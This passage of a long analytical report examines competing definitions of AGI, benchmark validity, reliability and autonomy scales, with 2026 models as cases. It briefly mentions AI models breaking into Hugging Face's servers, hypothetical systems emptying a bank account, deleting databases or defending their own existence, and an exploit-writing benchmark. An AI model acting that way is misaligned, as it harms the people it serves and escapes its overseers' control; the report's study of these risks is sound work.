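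Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer a scale to a single threshold. Their Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*, grade a system by how well it performs and by how wide a range of tasks it covers. They classified these examples in September 2023:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
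| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. Their definition doesn't require physical tasks, but it includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They rate autonomy on a separate scale.

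The levels can settle some disputes that are only about what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues placed 2023 claims that AGI had arrived at level 1, and the definition in OpenAI's charter closer to level 4. But these placements were approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for assigning levels.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system that translates Portuguese contracts better than 95 per cent of all adults may mostly have beaten people who don't know Portuguese, and could still be worse than nearly every professional translator.

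Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory and reasoning
- metacognition, which is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse
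- problem solving and social cognition, each of which combines several of the others

People and machines would take the same private tests with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, with no overall average. The profiles published so far describe imaginary systems, because good tests are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build these tests.

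Most people would fail the standard of scoring above the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that a system meeting it matches at least half of the people in the sample, but this understates the standard, because the half it outscores differs from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They aren't independent, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, the figure would be only about one in 11.

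### The claim that human-level AI already exists

Some researchers who argue that AGI is already here reject the demand that it be competent at everything. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed to the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data that models such as ChatGPT could handle. Above all, these models could take on a new task from a description or a few examples, while earlier systems did only what their engineers had planned for. They expected people to eventually recognize these models as the first examples of AGI, just as people now recognize the 1945 machine ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers are far faster and more reliable.

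Some critics say that to count as intelligent, a system must also work in a particular way, such as by manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. Block's lookup machine is a problem for this answer in principle, because it would pass any conversation test of limited length.

Morris and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that breadth has to come with reliable performance. A model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't yet general in a useful sense. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) described the claim as the latest of many premature ones, recalling that Marvin Minsky apparently once thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. That history is a reason for caution, but it can't show that a particular claim is wrong.

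Performance was a weaker objection by early 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego renewed the argument in the journal *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they think critics demand things of machines that they don't demand of people. No human knows everything or avoids all mistakes. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

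They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they cite a test where judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They say that leading models have reached both of these tiers. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about nine months later, is a strong candidate for this tier.

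In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI, which required flexible competence in new situations. Developers can train models for benchmarks, so high scores may not carry over to real use. They also describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people often held back while the models tended to give confident answers. This is a good reason to look beyond final answers, especially for anyone who must decide when a system's judgement needs checking.

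Other parts of the reply are weaker. It dismisses AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, on problems that were sometimes just obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. The reply also counts "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original criteria for AGI, but in Legg and Hutter's definition, which it cites, the environment supplies the goal. Hendrycks's definition, which Marcus also co-authored, doesn't require autonomy.

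Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. We call people intelligent to explain what they do because we don't fully know how their minds work. We know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. But a model that finds a proof and one that produces nonsense both predict text, so prediction doesn't explain the difference between them. The argument would also imply that people stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully understand the brain.

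A philosopher's blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), raises the more basic objection that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. They make a good case that current models have general intelligence in the everyday sense that people do, but this doesn't show that the models would get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI or meet the one in OpenAI's charter.

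### Economically valuable work

The definition in OpenAI's charter leaves mental abilities aside and asks whether "highly autonomous" systems do better than people at most economically valuable work.

Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on results and offers something to measure. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also think it implies that a system must be in use before it counts, even though law or custom might prevent a capable system from being used.

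"Most" is ambiguous too. In an economy with 60 hours of care work at $15 an hour and 40 hours of programming at $60, a system that beats people only at programming does 40 per cent of the work measured in hours, but 73 per cent measured in wages. These shares can also change. If a machine makes some kind of work very cheap, that work's share of economic value may shrink, and people could again be better at most of the valuable work.

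Some definitions go further and measure intelligence directly by money earned. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within months. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist". Morris and colleagues added that pursuing only profit could encourage a system to behave in ways nobody wants.

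### The AGI clause

For several years the meaning of AGI also affected a contract. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that gave it rights only to technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, so OpenAI could in principle limit its main investor's rights by declaring that it had. OpenAI's charter gave no test for making that decision.

The companies reportedly came to treat AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, a definition that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. A profit threshold is easier to check than the charter's wording, but profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do. If two companies had equally brilliant systems and kept undercutting each other's prices, both might fall short of $100 billion.

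On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement. Scientific American reported that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft would have rights to later models through 2032 even if the panel confirmed the claim. An interested party would no longer make the decision, but the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI.

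The companies removed the clause in April 2026. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether he was right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also published new company principles in April. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on future AGI and more on the present.

### Tests of paid work

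Researchers who want to know whether AI can do people's jobs have started testing it on real assignments. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the percentage of comparisons in which the experts rate the AI's work as good or better.

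At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A high score doesn't mean the model could do the whole job. Each task comes with instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and may discover halfway through that the plan was wrong.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields including architecture, video animation and game development. Each project consists of the original brief, the client's files and the work that a freelancer delivered. On average, a project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent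 at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

The two launch results, published about a month apart, are easier to reconcile than they look. A client who orders an animated advertisement won't accept one with the wrong logo, however good the rest is. If an agent had a 70 per cent chance of doing each of a project's ten parts acceptably, independently of the others, it would do all ten acceptably in under 3 per cent of projects. The projects also involve more video and three-dimensional design than most office work does. All these scores are from 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

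Burnell and colleagues think tests of mental abilities must be complemented by tests of real work. A work test can show an employer that a system fails at bookkeeping, and an ability test can help determine whether the cause is poor arithmetic, poor memory or trouble reading a scanned receipt.

### Ability without replacement

A system could match a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks's domains and still replace few workers. Most well-educated adults can't rewire a house or remove an appendix, and the definition leaves out specialized know-how and physical skill. An employer also has little reason to use a system that does a clerk's work perfectly but costs ten times the clerk's wage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use the separate term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

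This gap weakens one of the arguments against Chen and colleagues. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and find such modest effects hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But slow adoption, high costs or legal restrictions could keep the gains that small even if the systems were very capable.

Economic success doesn't establish general ability either. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A company could also replace a department with a dozen narrow programs, none of which would count as an AGI on any test of human abilities.

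The two definitions also differ on whether an AGI must be autonomous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the CHC definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt before using its abilities. A model might therefore score 100 per cent and still do nothing until someone typed a question. OpenAI's charter defines an AGI as highly autonomous, so anyone who applies the charter's label to a system has to show its autonomy first and can't use the label as evidence of it.

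## Why benchmarks disagree about the same system

OpenAI published dozens of widely varying benchmark scores with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI also lists as a computer-use test, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Someone could accurately quote the FrontierMath score to argue that AGI had arrived, or the AutomationBench score to dispute that.

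A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found no generally accepted test. For some proposals, including Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The paper also separated Astra's results from those of OpenAI's other systems. A stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra then converted the proof into a form a computer could check. Crediting both achievements to "AI" can easily make one system look more general than it is.

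### Ten tasks and a bet

Hours after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus called the declaration an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose for a bet in December 2024.

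Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four test the limits of the most proficient people. In the order they list them, these seem to be:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
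- The most proficient people: write Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays, make Nobel-standard discoveries, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

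A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still have to do two of the four hardest, and very few people have managed even one of those. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems right. Marcus also co-authored Hendrycks's definition, which only requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, so he has backed two quite different standards.

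Some recent results bear on the bet. Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, although they were small grid games rather than commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but a clarification to the bet suggests requiring a system to succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate for a Nobel-standard discovery, but Alpöge guided the approach, and the bet requires "little or no human involvement". The proof also came from Claude rather than Astra, and the bet rules out using ten completely separate systems. The bet also suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Its judges have about a year left before the deadline.

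### Astra under seven definitions

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in conversation (Turing) | Judges took the older GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time | Would probably pass | A test of Astra itself |
| Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Near-perfect play in small games | None, because the scale has no pass mark | A reference machine and far more varied environments |
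| Efficient learning (Chollet) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Learns these games about as efficiently as people | A measure of its priors, and tasks other than games |
| A human range of abilities (Hendrycks) | No published score | None | Scores in all ten domains, especially memory storage |
| Levels of AGI (Morris) | High scores in mathematics, science and coding | At least "Emerging", and "Competent" is plausible | An agreed set of tasks, with scores from skilled adults |
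| Economically valuable work (the charter) | 72.6%, 59.3% and 41.4% on three tests of computer use and office work | Not shown | Human scores on the same tasks, their share of the economy, and evidence of autonomy |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the bet | Learned new games and formalized a major proof | Undecided | A ruling from the judges |

Newer models change the table less than one might expect. GPT-6.2 got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but the row on learning still lacks the same evidence. The Riemann proof strengthens the case for AI in the last row, but not the case for Astra. Much of the dispute about Astra is over how it would do on tests that nobody has run, and further argument about the meaning of "intelligence" can't settle that.

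### What a score is evidence for

FrontierMath and AutomationBench don't contradict each other, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at office work. It is harder to tell whether either test has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is said to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. An AI model screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 to study. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the designers wanted to measure, their tasks and scoring methods, and what they claimed from the results.

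Of the papers reviewed, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4 per cent of the papers included a human baseline, so most of the benchmarks couldn't support a claim of human-level ability even if they were otherwise sound.

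A familiar test can mislead in subtle ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a calculator-free mathematics exam. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't directly assess most of the tests in OpenAI's launch post. When two of its reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Still, the 16 per cent figure for statistical testing is low enough that it would be poor even if it were somewhat off.

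Researchers can also examine validity by checking whether tests with the same label rank models in the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, often ranked models no more similarly than tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A good BBQ score that a company presents as evidence of fairness may therefore mostly reflect its model's reasoning ability.

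Desai and colleagues compared rankings, but benchmarks can agree on rankings and still disagree about a single system, just as two exams can rank a class in the same order even if everyone passes one and fails the other. The verdict on a single system depends on how hard the test is and where someone sets the pass mark. Rankings can also differ between benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 10 points below Astra on FrontierMath but 8 points above it on Humanity's Last Exam.

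### Which people and what pass mark

Information Age reported that Rebecca Johnson's questions about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" included "Which humans?" The same score on Humanity's Last Exam could count as superhuman or as a failure, depending on the answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam as 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, at the frontier of human knowledge. Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools, which may well be more than any one person could manage unaided across so many subjects, and less than a panel with an expert in each subject would get.

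Pass marks cause similar trouble. If "most" economically valuable work means more than half, Astra seems to pass on Agents' Last Exam and fail on AutomationBench. Neither result shows whether Astra can do most of that work, because a benchmark's tasks aren't a representative sample of the economy. Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld also includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra finished, which is the figure an employer who needs finished work would want.

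### Questions a model may have met before

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or very similar ones. A good score may then reflect memorization rather than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

OpenAI reports, for example, that its model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have met those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39 per cent. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure needn't explain the whole drop. The original test also understated Astra's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 per cent to Sol's 78.5 on the older flaws, but 39 to 5.5 on the recent ones, a sevenfold difference.

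Texas A&M (2026) reports that the team behind Humanity's Last Exam kept most of its questions private so that models couldn't memorize the answers. Developers can still tune their methods to the type of question, even when they can't see the questions themselves. Bean and colleagues think that widely used benchmarks become less informative in this way even when everyone acts in good faith.

### Right once and right every time

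Most published scores also show models at their best. The scores in OpenAI's launch post are the highest Astra achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so they may not all come from the same setting. A customer who uses a cheap, low-effort setting for everything may get noticeably worse results.

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this kind of difference. The test has 544 easy questions, which leading models often failed to answer correctly every time. The researchers wrote questions that at least one model had got wrong and kept those that at least three of four people could answer. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and tested every model on each question six times without tools.

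The strictest score is the chance that every answer in a family of questions is correct when four of the model's six answers to each question are drawn at random. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right is 95.8 per cent accurate, but its strictest score for that family is 33 per cent. This is because there are 15 ways to draw four answers to the question with the mistake, and only 5 of them leave the mistake out.

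| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in a family | Right every time in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The newer Astra's shortfall on the strictest score was 7.6 points, down from its predecessor's 16.6, though its single-try score was only one point higher.

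The score for being right every time matters more when nobody checks the answers. A person who checks each answer can reject a bad one and ask again, and these models nearly always get at least one attempt right. Without a checker, the first answer takes effect. An automated process may also make the same small judgement thousands of times on slightly different inputs, much like the variants in a family. If a system got each step of a 100-step task right 96.8 per cent of the time, independently and without being able to fix mistakes, it would finish without an error about 4 per cent of the time. That is much too low as a forecast, because real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, and everyday steps are probably easier for them than questions chosen to catch models out. Even so, a single-try score in the nineties gives little assurance that a system can complete a long task unchecked.

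The kind of mistakes a model makes also matters. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Testers can identify the consistent failures in advance and send similar cases to a person. But a model can pass a test on a question it only sometimes gets right, then fail when someone relies on it.

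About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, reports consistent weaknesses of the same sort. Counting coffee mugs seems close to the trivial tasks on which Toby Walsh had expected Astra to do worse than a child, though nobody tested children on these questions.

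The results don't show that people are more reliable. A single person answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is lower than Astra's score, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could get all the variants right repeatedly. If people's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. But people and models found different things difficult. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. A supervisor who expects a machine to make mistakes where a person would is therefore likely to check answers that don't need checking.

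### Judging the definitions themselves

Since the definitions disagree, one could try to decide which of them deserves authority. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, offers a framework for doing so. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, grades a definition as low, partial or high on five points:

- whether it supplies a test that a system could fail
- whether it requires breadth
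- whether it is clear about the role of autonomy
- whether it specifies a standard of comparison, such as a particular group of people
- whether its meaning stays stable over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict and who is allowed to certify one. The framework has no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose.

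Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the strong claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified only under a definition that counts performance on a chosen set of tasks, and that definition had the weakest grades of the five main types, with one "partial" and four "lows". The claim was not certified under Hendrycks's definition, Chollet's definition or the Levels of AGI. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers broadly.

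The result follows closely from how Aguilera Briones worded the claim. Beating people at "many" tasks satisfies a definition that counts tasks but not one that requires every major ability. Aguilera Briones also did all the scoring, so nobody knows whether other people would give the same grades. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before several models passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so the verdict under Chollet's definition should be reassessed. The more durable finding is that someone can invoke the prestige of "a well-educated adult" without accepting the full range of abilities that Hendrycks's version of that standard requires.

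### Empty or only vague

One response is to give up on the term "AGI". Sam Altman recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, and Johnson thinks no construct is stable enough to judge Astra against. If they are right, "AGI" is a label like "next-generation", with no fixed standard for deciding whether Astra qualifies.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area. Nobody can say exactly where the region around San Francisco begins, but a driver leaving Chicago knows which way to go, and someone in downtown Oakland knows they have arrived. The comparison suggests that the vagueness of "AGI" causes trouble only for systems near the boundary.

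The milder view explains the clear cases better, because the definitions wouldn't agree on them so much if the term were empty. A pocket calculator and Deep Blue fail every definition in the table that has a pass mark. A system that learned as efficiently as people, matched them in all ten of Hendrycks's domains and did most of their jobs unaided would meet nearly all of those definitions.

Astra is harder to classify than an ordinary borderline case because it is far beyond most people in some respects and behind them in others. Definitions of AGI that agreed about earlier systems can therefore disagree about Astra. "Is it AGI?" was a good question to ask about GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because every serious definition led to the same answer. For Astra, the question needs to specify a definition, a comparison group and a pass mark.

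## From intelligence to acting without human direction

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence, a comparison group and a pass mark, and Astra passed, they still wouldn't know what Astra would do if its users left it running for a month. Showing that a system can act without human direction takes different evidence from showing that it will, and whether anyone should allow it is a separate question. A bookkeeper may be able to move all of a firm's money abroad but have no wish to, and the firm may still require a second signature on large payments.

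"Will" is also ambiguous when applied to AI systems. Companies that advertise autonomy mostly mean that a customer can hand over a task without supervising the work, while people who warn about runaway AI mostly mean that a system might take on tasks nobody gave it.

### Definitions with and without autonomy

Among the main definitions of general intelligence, only the one in OpenAI's charter requires autonomy. The definitions from Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hendrycks do not specify whether a system would start anything by itself.

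Hendrycks and colleagues, who keep Replacement AI apart from AGI, do the same for two other kinds of AI, either of which could arrive before or after AGI:

- **Self-sustaining AI** can operate by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can carry out the whole of AI research and development without human input, and so produce much more advanced systems.

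A computer worm that spreads across a network and resists removal is already partly self-sustaining, though it has hardly any intelligence. Even a system with a perfect AGI score might be unable to sustain itself, for example because it has no way to pay for its electricity.

Calling a system an "agent" doesn't settle how autonomous it is either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed sequence of steps could meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's. This confusion has practical effects, as in a study cited by Lassiter and Bent where some users of agents misunderstood when they had to take over.

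### Two scales of autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade performance and breadth in their Levels of AGI and put autonomy on a separate scale. That scale starts at level 0, where a person does everything without AI.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | General AI that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Reading a sign with a translation app | None, since competent narrow AI is enough |
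| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarizing a set of documents | Emerging |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training with a chess program that analyses play | Competent |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone (none in 2023) | Exceptional |

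Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving examiner will still want the candidate to steer.

Morris and colleagues assume that a system at level 5, the top of their scale, acts in line with human wishes without continuous oversight and consults someone when it should. A system that ran unattended for a month and emptied its owner's bank account would be autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't fit that description. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding how to work with a well-behaved system than for describing a badly behaved one.

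Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate more of the ingredients. They grade a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is the power to perceive and change an environment. It depends on how much the system can change and on whether the environment is simulated, physical, or one that the system can affect only through people.
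- **Goal complexity** rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. At the top, the system can generate goals of its own.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks the system can handle.

Their profiles of four older systems show how far the dimensions can come apart:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
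| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four systems and has the most power to do harm, but it is less general than a 2022 chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that one model's profile can change greatly with its tools and surroundings, so a regulator who assesses only the model could miss most of the risk.

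Their three kinds of environment don't cover every case, though. Software that breaks into a company's servers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026, doesn't handle physical objects, work through people, or act in a simulation. For software agents, it seems better to ask directly how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think developers should aim for full autonomy, because the person in charge would lose control. They make an exception for systems with contained effects, limited abilities and behaviour that reliably matches what people want. Their view is about what to permit, so it would hold even if full autonomy were technically easy.

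### Task length as a measure

Autonomy scales depend on the judgement of whoever assigns the levels. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon, a number that people often quote instead of an autonomy level. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

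To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. The researchers mark every attempt as a pass or a fail, then fit a curve of this form:

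p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Progress has since been faster. Cotra (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model.

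For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, since few people have done them.

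The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

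METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, and that it is a mistake to read it, as people most commonly do, as how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so someone else has already decided what the agent should do and what counts as done.

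An agent's horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, which is a low standard for work that nobody checks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon followed that rule, it would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Real failures are less evenly spread. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks fell into each group could safely delegate more than the average success rate suggests.

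Horizons look much shorter on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. As Faisal reports the figures, models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart come out 33 and 41 times higher. Those extrapolations convert scores on other benchmarks into METR's units, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But Epoch AI, a research organization, found a similar weakness when it tried models on its own staff's tasks. None of the six it tested met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

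These results are evidence of what a system could do alone, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous it is, because an agent that can't complete long tasks can still delete a database.

### From intelligence to dangerous goals

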